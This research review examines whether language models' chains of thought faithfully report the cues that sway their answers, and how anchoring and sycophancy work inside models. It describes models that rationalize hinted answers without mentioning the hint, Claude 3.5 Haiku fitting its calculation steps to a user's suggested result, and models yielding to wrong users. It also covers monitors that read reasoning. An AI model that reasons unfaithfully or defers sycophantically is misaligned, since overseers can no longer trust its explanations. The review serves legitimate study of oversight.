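| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
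| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The judge's rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

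Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than cues that involve breaking rules, but only the judge's scores support this. By the other method, models acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other cue. The results probably differ because the keyword step accepts any chain of thought with a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Models seem to mention the professor almost every time but often then argue for the answer as if they had reached it independently.

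(Young calls the professor's opinion a sycophancy cue, although it is closer to a test of authority bias.)

How often models acknowledge the cue also depends on which part of the output is checked. In a separate keyword count, about 87.5 percent of chains of thought acknowledged it, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers that a user would read. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and a model may leave out the cue along with everything else.

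### Following a cue and mentioning it

In a second study, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran over 9,000 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under an ordinary prompt, models mentioned the cue in only 20.7 percent of all trials, but these include trials where the model ignored the cue and answered correctly. The low rate therefore doesn't measure how often models leave out a cue that changed their answer. In one such trial, a tag claimed that GDP stands for "General Development Plan". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer without discussing the tag, and this omission doesn't make its explanation worse.

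Mehta calls sycophancy cues, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B, especially dangerous. In a comparison of seven kinds of cue, models followed sycophancy cues most often, in 45.5 percent of trials, and mentioned them in 43.6 percent. Both percentages are shares of the same 110 or so trials, which means models followed the cue in about 50 and mentioned it in about 48. Those 48 could include nearly all of the 50 or none of them, so the percentages don't show how often models followed a cue without mentioning it. The test also had no matched control, so some models might have chosen the suggested answer even without the cue.

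The main experiment, which used two kinds of cue, is more informative. Models followed the cue in 1,281 trials and mentioned it in 899 of those, or 70 percent, which is close to Young's overall figure. But a third of the trials used a prompt that told models to report any hints, and every response to that prompt counted as a mention. The 382 cases without a mention therefore all came from the 3,819 trials that used the other two prompts. In 10 percent of those trials, the model chose the suggested wrong answer and didn't mention the cue.

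When asked afterwards, models reported noticing the cue in 99.4 percent of trials under the ordinary prompt. Mehta concludes that they deliberately left it out of their explanations. However, the follow-up question was about hints, and the original prompt was still in the conversation, so a model could find the cue then even if the cue had played no part in its earlier reasoning. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have inflated the figure.

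In a smaller experiment, ordering models to report hints raised the share of trials where they followed the cue from 29.5 to 53.2 percent, perhaps because the order drew their attention to the cue, although the questions weren't matched between conditions. When a prompt contained no cue, models told to look for one still appeared to report one 68.2 percent of the time. That figure may be too high, because a keyword search detected the reports. Its keywords included "hint" and "notice", so a model that wrote "I don't notice any hints" could have counted as reporting one.

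### Why the rates differ

A single model can get very different scores. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6 percent of cases, but reported fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Together with the other studies, this gives five figures for DeepSeek-R1:

| Study | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mentions among answers that the cue changed | 39% |
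| Young | The same, with more explicit cues and a different judge | 74.8% |
| Mehta | Keywords in all trials, including those where the cue had no effect | 32.3% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hint | Acknowledged hints in logic puzzles | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | Reported hints in logic puzzles | Under 2% |

Young suggests that his rate for DeepSeek-R1 is higher than Chen and colleagues' partly because his cues were more explicit. For example, one of their cues implied the expected answer in a piece of code, whereas his gave it in plain English. He adds that the model may have changed since the earlier test.

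Models may also leave a hint out of their explanations because it agrees with their own reasoning. A wrong hint conflicts with that reasoning and gives the model something to discuss, which could explain why models mention harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Tests with planted hints mostly use wrong ones, so they may overestimate how often models report influences that point to the right answer.

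Cues also matter outside exam questions. An assistant that can read a user's email may infer the user's politics and adjust its advice. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put information about the user's preferences either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

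They also set a stricter standard than a mention, counting a chain of thought only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. A model that notes that the user is conservative, then argues for a conservative position as if on its merits, would pass the usual test but fail this one.

All 15 open models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo did well in Young's test, but the cue there was always in the prompt itself. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap, and Mehta found almost no benefit from such a warning.

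The rates depend so heavily on these choices that a figure like 25 or 70 percent reflects the test at least as much as the model. But none of the studies found a model that, under an ordinary prompt, consistently acknowledged the cues that changed its answers.

### Can an explanation be faithful if it leaves out the cue?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. The computation behind an answer is spread across a huge number of operations, so any description in a few sentences has to leave things out. Their title responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a position paper that warns against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

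Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to think of three good arguments for B and none for C. The model writes down the three arguments and chooses B because of them. Its chain of thought helped produce the answer, even though it doesn't mention the professor. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds a reason why models might omit such a hint. Writing down the result of a calculation helps a model because it can use the result later, but it doesn't need to mention a hint to reach the answer.

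When Zaman and Srivastava ran the usual test on three small models, at least 80 percent of the changed answers came with no mention of the cue, consistent with earlier results. They then applied four other measures.

The first test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text affected it. The answer changed for over 20 percent of the supposedly unfaithful chains of thought in many settings, and for up to 60 percent in one. By this measure, most of them made no difference to the answer.

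The second test alters the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then has the model answer without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the step reflected something the model relied on. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained such a step. Gemma-3-4B did worse on this test and better on the first.

The third measure asks whether the model would mention the cue if it had more attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled chains of thought mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ does is

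$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor cue and 16 attempts, this reached almost 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B and stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. With a data tag or a visual marker as the cue, extra attempts made little difference.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whatever the reason for the omissions. If a model mentions the cue in only 10 percent of runs, the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81 percent. Zaman and Srivastava argue that occasional lucky mentions would produce similar curves for every cue. But the curves would differ if models mentioned some cues less often than others. A cue mentioned in 0.1 percent of runs would reach only 1.6 percent after 16 attempts and look flat. A user or overseer also usually reads just one chain of thought.

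The fourth measure is the most convincing. It separates the cue's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. Let $q$ be the question and $q^+$ the question with the cue, and let $c$ and $c^+$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the cued answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(q^+, c) - p(q, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(q, c^+) - p(q, c)$$

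For example, suppose the cued answer has a probability of 20 percent without the cue. Adding the cue but keeping the original chain of thought raises it to 45 percent, so the direct effect is 25 percentage points. Removing the cue but inserting the chain of thought the model wrote with the cue present gives 40 percent, so the indirect effect is 20 points.

With the professor cue, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the professor. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size. The direct effect was generally larger with the data tag, which gives away the answer, and the indirect effect was larger with the visual marker.

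The language model that checked for mentions of the cue when these cases were selected was unreliable. Its precision was 36 percent, and its recall was 31 percent, so it missed about two thirds of the real mentions. Some chains of thought in the "unfaithful" group may therefore have mentioned the cue. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two measures using only chains of thought that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

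A chain of thought that omits the cue often still helps determine the answer, so the objection succeeds against the claim that such text is merely a story made up after the decision. The objection is also a good reason to reject Mehta's language about models choosing to hide things, since a model can omit a cue without trying to conceal it.

Despite this objection, the explanation still can't be trusted as an account of why the model answered as it did. If the professor's opinion changed the model's answer from C to B, someone who reads three arguments for B will wrongly expect the model to answer B without the professor's opinion. An explanation that omits the deciding factor isn't faithful in the sense that matters for catching biases, even if every sentence in it influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's own results include many such cases.

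A mention doesn't show that a cue affected the answer either, since a model can mention a cue that had no effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between mentioning an authority's opinion and signs of its influence inside the model, but they couldn't establish one with only 30 cases.

### A calculation worked backwards

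Researchers at Anthropic have traced a case where the chain of thought was misleading in a more specific way. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, a problem that included multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5. The model can't easily compute such a cosine on its own. The user added that they had got 4.

The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, the answer the user had suggested. The researchers traced which internal representations had produced the 0.8 and found that it depended on the user's 4. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to the suggested answer, though its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, wrote that Claude decides what number the calculation should end with and then works out steps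 that get there.

In an easier problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8, and the trace showed that it had calculated the root. Both chains of thought contain the same 0.8 and the same multiplication, so someone who read only those couldn't tell which value the model had calculated and which it had chosen to fit.

This case also shows that an explanation can influence the answer without being faithful. The 0.8 could well have helped the model write 4 at the end, and if so, the text would score well on a measure of indirect effects. But the text presents 0.8 as the value of the cosine when the model had picked it for a different reason, which is worse than leaving something out.

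A trace of one prompt can't show how common this is. Two studies suggest that it isn't an isolated case. Both used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that, before a model had written any of its chain of thought, probes could predict whether it would rationalize a hinted answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write out any reasoning. That is compatible with Zaman and Srivastava's results, since a model can lean towards an answer early and still be influenced by what it then writes.

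### Training models to report the cue

If the problem is that a reader can't predict what the model would have answered without the cue, developers can train the model to make that prediction possible. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in five steps:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and the same question without it.
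2. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the chain of thought and the answer. It then predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's influence openly. It has up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
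5. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The whole process then repeats, for up to six rounds.

The training also discourages models from citing a cue that had no effect, because that would mislead the simulator too. This safeguard is important because Mehta's models often seemed to report cues that weren't there.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. The prompt ends with the opinion that the answer is no. Before training, the model answered "yes" when the prompt left out this opinion. When the prompt included it, the model noted the opinion, argued that eating the doughnut was minor, and answered "no". After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut would usually count as unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to "no" to match the user's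 view.

The trained model is just as sycophantic as before, since the method rewards it for reporting the influence and not for resisting it. But a reader can now see what the model would otherwise have answered. (Hase and Potts write that the original chain of thought didn't mention the user's opinion at all. In fact it did, without presenting the opinion as the reason for the answer, which is the distinction that Gema and colleagues draw between mentioning a preference and recording a decision to follow it.)

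On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor read GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought to detect answers that a planted cue had changed. Its detection rate rose from 12 percent before training to 87 percent afterwards, with a false-alarm rate below 3 percent. To check that the improvement came from the chain of thought, Hase and Potts also used a monitor that saw only the final answer, and it performed about the same before and after training. They needed this check because the answer alone can reveal a lot about whether a cue changed it. In the study by Li and colleagues, both a monitor and a simple rule that ignored the reasoning correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones.

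Instructions worked less well than training. Hase and Potts asked the model Qwen3-235B for exhaustive reasoning, and even described the test to it, but the best of these prompts scored 25 points below training on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. More reasoning effort barely helped GPT-OSS-120B. Another method, steering, adds or removes a direction in a model's activations while it runs. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), steering raised the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the cue from 47 to 54 percent in Gemma-3 12B, without making the model follow the cue more often. It did not substantially change the overall rate in the other models.

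The training carried over to cues and subjects the model hadn't seen, but it had little effect on cues against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment that marks it as incorrect. On the combined measure, Qwen3-235B improved from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer and only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one. Training also lowered accuracy, usually by one or two percentage points.

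Hase and Potts also tried the method on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of a mixture of minerals. The simulator's predictions improved by only about 2 points on these variations, and on some sets of questions the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations. Training on planted cues also didn't help with ordinary variations, or the reverse. So a model that has learned to report the influence of a professor's opinion may still give a poor account of everything else that affects its answers.

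## What happens inside a model when an anchor or a frame moves its answer?

In the small open models that researchers have traced, an anchor affects the answer mainly through a small fraction of the connections between the model's internal parts. About two thirds of those connections are the same for low and high anchors. There is much less evidence about framing.

A language model computes its answer in layers. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to these numbers using attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and can carry a number from the start of a prompt to the end, where the model produces its answer. MLPs transform the information at each token separately.

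### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching finds the components of a model that carry an anchor's effect. The researcher runs the model on the matched control prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the anchored prompt with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the answer moves back towards the control answer, that component carried some of the anchor's effect.

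This requires a single number for how far the answer has moved. Owusu and colleagues use the difference between two of the model's scores:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor option})$$

In the earlier Moon example, the slot-machine number raised the score of the anchor option from 1 to 1.5 while the correct option stayed at 2, so $m$ fell from 1 to 0.5. Suppose that giving one attention head its control activations raises $m$ to 0.6. That head accounts for 0.1 of the 0.5 drop, or a fifth of the effect.

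Patching every component this way takes a separate run for each, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a thousand attention heads and far more connections. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate:

$$\text{effect of patching } a \approx (a_{\text{control}} - a_{\text{anchored}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The first factor is how much the anchor changed the activation $a$. The second is a derivative, the rate at which $m$ changes with $a$, and one standard calculation gives the derivatives for all activations at once. If the anchor lowered an activation by 2, and $m$ rises by 0.05 per unit of that activation, patching the activation should raise $m$ by about 0.1.

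The estimate assumes that $m$ keeps changing at the same rate, which may not hold for large changes. A refined version averages the derivative over several points between the two prompts.

### Tracing the slot-machine number

Owusu and colleagues applied this to their 100 slot-machine questions and the matched controls. They used four models, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

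They first checked that $m$ measures anchoring. It fell on average in all four models, by between 0.12 (the Llama base model with low anchors) and 7.10 (the post-trained Qwen model with high anchors). Under softmax, a fall of 0.12 cuts the odds of the correct option against the anchor option by 11 percent, while a fall of 7.10 divides them by about 1,200. Even in the second case, the average estimate moved by only a fifth of the range of options. If the model starts out very confident, the correct option can lose nearly all its lead and still be ahead.

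So $m$ is an imperfect measure of how far the estimate moves. Across questions, its correlation with the shift in the estimate ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Which model appears more biased can also depend on the measure used. With high anchors, $m$ fell by 1.41 in the post-trained Llama model and by 0.31 in the base model, but the average estimate moved by only 2.3 percent of the range in the post-trained model, compared with 4.2 percent in the base model.

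The researchers then ranked the components and connections by attribution patching and kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit. To test a circuit, they ran the control prompt, left the circuit's activations alone, and overwrote everything else with activations from the anchored prompt. Recovery is the share of the difference in $m$ that the circuit restores by itself:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

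Here $m_{\text{anchored}}$ is the value of $m$ when all the activations come from the anchored prompt. In the Moon example, if $m$ is 0.95 when only the circuit keeps its control activations, recovery is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.9.

They measured how much of the effect circuits of ten sizes recovered, from 0.1 percent of the model to all of it, and plotted recovery against size. The area under that curve is high if small circuits recover most of the effect.

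| What the method ranks | Derivative | Area under the recovery curve |
|---|---|---|
| Components | At one point | 0.36–0.67 |
| Components | Averaged | 0.60–0.71 |
| Connections | At one point | 0.84–0.96 |
| Connections | Averaged | 0.92–0.97 |
| Random connections | None | 0.25–0.33 |

The floor for these scores is 0.25. The two largest circuits contained 50 and 100 percent of the model. Even if the 50 percent circuit recovers nothing, the full model recovers everything, and the area under the straight line between those two points is 0.25. The weakest result for components, 0.36, is therefore not far above chance.

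Recovery at a fixed small size is easier to interpret. With the best method, the top 5 percent of connections recovered between 41 and 107 percent of the effect, depending on the model and the anchor, while a random 5 percent recovered essentially none. (A figure above 100 percent means that $m$ ended up higher than in the control.)

Connections may do better than components simply because they are smaller pieces. An attention head passes its output to many later components, and a method that ranks whole components has to keep all of those connections or none. Owusu and colleagues note that connections also did better in earlier work on other tasks, so the advantage isn't specific to anchoring. Still, the result counts against the idea that a model contains a few "biased" components that a developer could remove.

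The circuits also contain a disproportionate number of connections between attention heads and MLPs, which make up 4 to 5 percent of all connections in these models but 18 to 31 percent of the most important 5 percent. Perhaps attention carries the number towards the answer and MLPs turn it into support for particular options. The experiment doesn't test this, because it identifies which connections matter, not what they compute.

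### Low anchors, high anchors and post-training

A low anchor and a high anchor push the answer in opposite directions, so a model could process them separately. Owusu and colleagues compared the circuits for the two kinds of anchor, each made up of the top 5 percent of connections. The circuits shared 66 to 71 percent of their connections, whereas two random selections of that size would share about 5 percent. When they tested each circuit on the opposite kind of anchor, the area under the recovery curve was 0.93 to 0.98, almost the same as on its own kind.

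Circuits from a base model and its post-trained version shared nearly as many connections, 64 to 66 percent. But some of these circuits worked poorly when the researchers swapped them between the two models. The table shows the recovery for circuits with 5 percent of the connections, where 1 is perfect recovery.

| Model and anchor in the test | Its own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version |
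|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen post-trained, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama post-trained, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen post-trained, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama post-trained, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Post-training seems to change the important connections more than the direction of the anchor does. On average, recovery was 0.18 away from 1 with a model's own circuit, 0.29 with the circuit for the opposite anchor, and 0.46 with the circuit from the other version of the model. In the clearest failure, recovery in the Qwen base model fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when the circuit came from the post-trained version.

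The area under the curve barely shows this. It is still 0.91 for the same Qwen failure, because nine tenths of the horizontal axis covers circuits with more than 10 percent of the connections, and those circuits recover most of the effect wherever they come from.

Single figures in the table are less reliable than the averages. The post-trained Llama model's circuit for low anchors did worse than its circuit for high anchors, so the ranking had missed a better set of connections. The Qwen base model's recovery with low anchors was only 0.29 with the post-trained model's circuit for low anchors, but 0.78 with that model's circuit for high anchors, which differs in both training and anchor direction. Post-training alone therefore can't easily explain the lower figure.

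Weakening these connections might therefore reduce the effect of both low and high anchors, but a developer would have to recheck the result after further training.

### Early layers or late layers?

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* concludes that anchoring happens mainly in a model's early layers. The evidence comes from activation patching in one model, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, on ten questions that had shown anchoring. In six, the model judged whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor before estimating it. In the other four, an irrelevant number came before the question.

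This version of patching has three runs. The clean run uses the full prompt, anchor included. The corrupted run adds random noise to important tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but puts back the clean activation for one token at one layer. The researchers then compare the probabilities that the three runs give to the next token:

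$$\Delta D = D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large $\Delta D$ means the restored activation brought back much of the original answer.

Restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" had a noticeable effect only before the middle layers. The effect wasn't clearly larger than that of restoring the subject of the question. The researchers suggest that anchoring happens mostly while the model is still combining tokens into words and phrases.

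The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Attention heads copy information forward, so once later tokens have picked up the anchor, restoring it at its original position should make little difference. Early layers would then look important for that token even if the anchor changed the answer in much later layers. A late effect would be easiest to see at the final token, but the results include that token only in an average. Adding noise is also a cruder comparison than a matched control, because it destroys the question along with the anchor.

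Owusu and colleagues' results partly agree. In both Llama models, the important connections were concentrated in earlier layers and became much rarer after the middle, but in both Qwen models they started mostly in the middle and late layers. Early anchoring may therefore be a feature of Llama rather than of language models in general. Within each model, the pattern across layers was almost identical for low and high anchors.

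### How much does the anchor contribute to the answer?

Researchers can also measure an anchor's influence without looking at activations, by deleting parts of the prompt. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo divided prompts modelled on the wheel-of-fortune experiment into four parts: an opening sentence, a question that asks for a comparison with the anchor, a question that asks for an estimate, and the anchor itself. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. The anchor's contribution to an answer $y$ is the average change in the logarithm of its probability when the anchor joins each combination $S$:

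$$\beta(y) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{S} \left[ \log P(y \mid S \text{ and anchor}) - \log P(y \mid S) \right]$$

This average is called a Banzhaf value and comes from the mathematics of voting, where it measures how much one voter affects the outcome.

Valencia-Clavijo computed it for every answer from 0% to 100% in six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. Raising the anchor usually raised the expected estimate. The typical shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment, although the models answered different questions. The anchor's contribution didn't always rise with the estimate, and in GPT-Neo 125M it often fell instead.

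This disagreement is probably due more to the measure than to the models. The study averages the contribution over all 101 answers. That average shows whether the anchor makes percentages more likely in general, but the estimate depends on which percentages gain relative to the others. Suppose a higher anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of "60%" and subtracts 3 from that of "10%". The average over these two answers falls by 1, but the estimate goes up.

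Valencia-Clavijo measures how much a part of the prompt affects the model's answer. This method would give the same result for two models that used the anchor in entirely different ways, and Valencia-Clavijo doesn't claim to have found an internal mechanism.

### A probe for bias, or for an instruction?

Patching starts from one prompt and its control. Probes look for a pattern across thousands of prompts. A linear probe takes a model's activations $h$ at one layer and calculates

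$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the activations belong to one of two groups. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe separates labelled examples as well as possible. If it then classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the difference between the groups. The model doesn't necessarily use that information to produce its answer.

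In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided biases into four families and trained probes on the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are much larger than the models in the patching studies. They also measured how an instruction against the bias changed the answers of these two models and GPT-4o mini.

| Family | What the tests cover | Probe accuracy | Effect of an instruction against the bias |
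|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Anchoring, framing and 28 others from Malberg and colleagues | 99.8% | Accuracy down 4.4 points |
| Information processing | Preferring an answer because of the order in which two appear | 98.2% | Accuracy down 1.1 points |
| Social | Guessing from stereotypes when the facts don't settle the question | 93.9% | Accuracy up 5.9 points |
| Response | Picking the first option in an opinion question | 99.2% | Independence from position up 40.5 points |

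The instructions had mixed effects even within a family. In the judgment tests, accuracy is how often the answer matches the one without the biasing feature. It rose from 18 to 24 percent for framing but fell from 43 to 22 percent for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight immediate rewards. The large gain for opinion questions may be partly due to the prompts, because the example with an instruction also lists its options in a different order.

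The probes averaged 97.8 percent accuracy, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that models represent cognitive biases as directions in their activations. Whether this follows depends on how the two groups of prompts differed.

In Huang and colleagues' first attempt, the control prompts contained an instruction to think carefully and the biased prompts didn't. The probes were over 99 percent accurate for all 30 judgment biases, even at the first layer. The researchers recognized that the probes were detecting the instruction.

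They then wrote new pairs in which both prompts mention the same mental shortcut, and the 97.8 percent comes from these pairs. In the judgment tests, for instance, one prompt describes similar past situations as a reliable guide to the future, and the other describes them as unreliable.

The probe may still be detecting an instruction, since one prompt tells the model to trust the shortcut and the other tells it to distrust it. Huang and colleagues reply that both prompts contain guidance with the same structure, and that for the tests of option order they also matched its length in tokens. The probe therefore can't separate the two groups by whether a prompt contains an instruction. They add that psychologists define a bias such as availability as the inappropriate use of a mental shortcut. On this view, a probe should find the model's policy of using or ignoring the shortcut.

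The reply addresses whether a prompt contains an instruction, but not what the instruction means. The two prompts still make opposite claims, and a model that understands English will represent that difference whether or not its answer is biased. The probe's training labels came from the prompts, so they didn't show which answers were biased. A better test would give every prompt the same guidance and check whether the probe can predict which answers an anchor will shift.

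Other results also suggest that the probes found something superficial. Huang and colleagues treat near-perfect accuracy in early layers as a sign of this. But for the judgment family, the new probes averaged 99.8 percent across all 80 layers, so every layer, including the first, must have scored at least about 85 percent. They also applied the probes while the models were writing their answers. For Llama and the response family, a probe that had been nearly perfect on the prompts then scored only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

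### Steering and its control

Steering is a stronger test than a probe because it changes the model's activations and measures the effect on its answers. Huang and colleagues subtracted a direction $v$ from the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

They obtained $v$ by averaging the activations for prompts that endorse a shortcut and subtracting the average for prompts that warn against it. The number $\alpha$ sets how strong the steering is. They report that steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent at the best settings.

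Steering needs a control, and the natural one here is a random direction of the same length. In this experiment, random directions reduced bias about as much as learned ones. For judgment biases in Llama, the share of biased answers fell by 0.121 with the learned direction and by 0.111 with a random one. None of the eight comparisons (four bias families in each of two models) showed a significant difference, and in three of them the random direction did slightly better. A direction learned from one family also worked about as well on the other families.

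Huang and colleagues infer that the learned directions capture a broad structure related to bias. A simpler explanation is that any large disturbance changes a model's answers, and some of the new ones no longer count as biased. In an early trial, a strength of 0.5 reduced accuracy from 100 to 6.7 percent on ten elementary questions, such as naming the capital of France. The best settings for Llama used strengths between 1.6 and 3.0.

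Steering also harms other abilities more than the paper's abstract suggests. Steering Qwen against judgment biases lowered its average score on 25 standard tests of ability by 19.0 percentage points, and its score on a set of medical exam questions by 50.5 points. When Qwen was steered against the social and response families of bias, its average loss was about one point or less. Llama's result in the abstract, a loss of almost nothing on the same 25 tests, comes from a steering strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5 to 9 percent.

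So there is no good evidence yet that these directions carry the biases, or that steering along them removes a bias without damaging the model. The patching results are better supported because the experiments compare prompts that differ only in the number and test the circuits against random connections.

### Beyond nine options

Even the patching results depend on the multiple-choice format. Owusu and colleagues varied the number of options and counted the questions where a low anchor lowered the estimate *and* a high anchor raised it. For the post-trained Qwen model, this happened on 66 percent of questions when there were nine options but only 2 percent when there were two. With two options, high anchors lowered its average estimate. A circuit found in one format may therefore not explain anchoring in another, and nobody has yet tested these circuits on open-ended estimates.

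The choice of $m$ also matters because $m$ compares only two of the nine options. If a slot machine showing 49 moves a model's answer from 27 to 31 days, much of the change is in the score of an option that $m$ ignores. Owusu and colleagues warn that a measure based on the whole range of answers might identify other connections.

In a reasoning model, an anchor could also affect the answer through the chain of thought. To test this, researchers would have to trace the anchor through hundreds or thousands of generated tokens. Outside researchers also can't patch the strongest commercial models, because patching requires access to the activations.

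Framing remains the largest gap. *CogBias* includes it, but only as one of 30 judgment biases that contribute to a single direction, so the result isn't specific to framing. A patching experiment on framing would also be harder to design, because any description of the disease problem has to present the outcomes in some way, whereas a slot machine can show XX instead of a number. Researchers could patch activations from the "lives saved" prompt into the "deaths" prompt and look for the connections that reverse the choice. This would show how the two wordings lead to different answers, but not which wording moved the model away from what it would otherwise have chosen.

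## What happens inside a model when it agrees with a mistaken user?

When a user states a wrong answer, a model often fails to select the correct one, although it answers correctly when nobody states an opinion. The best evidence comes from small open models answering factual questions. Asking only "Are you sure?" affects the model through partly different components, and the model may then still represent the correct answer internally while writing a wrong one.

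The difference matters for safety. If a model works out the correct answer and then replaces it with the user's, its behaviour resembles lying, and an overseer could in principle read the correct answer from its activations. If the user's opinion stops the model from ever selecting the correct answer, the activations may not contain that answer.

### Watching the answer form

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models of similar size on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. One prompt contained only the question, and another added "I believe the right answer is" and a randomly chosen wrong option. When the prompt included this opinion, the models chose the user's option 63.7 percent of the time on average. That figure includes questions that a model couldn't answer correctly anyway, so it overstates how often the opinion turned a correct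 answer into a wrong one.

To find out when the answer changes, they used a method called the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model normally converts activations into scores for the next token only after its last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer, which gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped there. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores $l$ of the four options so that the favourite always gets 1 and the least favoured gets 0:

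$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

In Llama, which has 32 layers, neither prompt produced a clear favourite in the first ten. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulled ahead with the plain prompt, while the user's answer pulled ahead when the prompt included the user's opinion. With the opinion present, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer at any layer. So despite the paper's title, the logit lens doesn't show the model reaching the correct answer and then overriding it.

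However, the logit lens detects only information already in the form the model uses to output a token, so the correct answer could still be present in another form.

Wang and colleagues also patched activations between the two prompts. They report that patching in one direction reduced sycophancy in Llama by 36 percent, and patching in the other raised it to 47 percent. They conclude that late layers cause the sycophancy. But they patched layer 32, just before the model converts its activations into an answer. A patch there would change the answer even if the user's opinion had first taken effect in an earlier layer.

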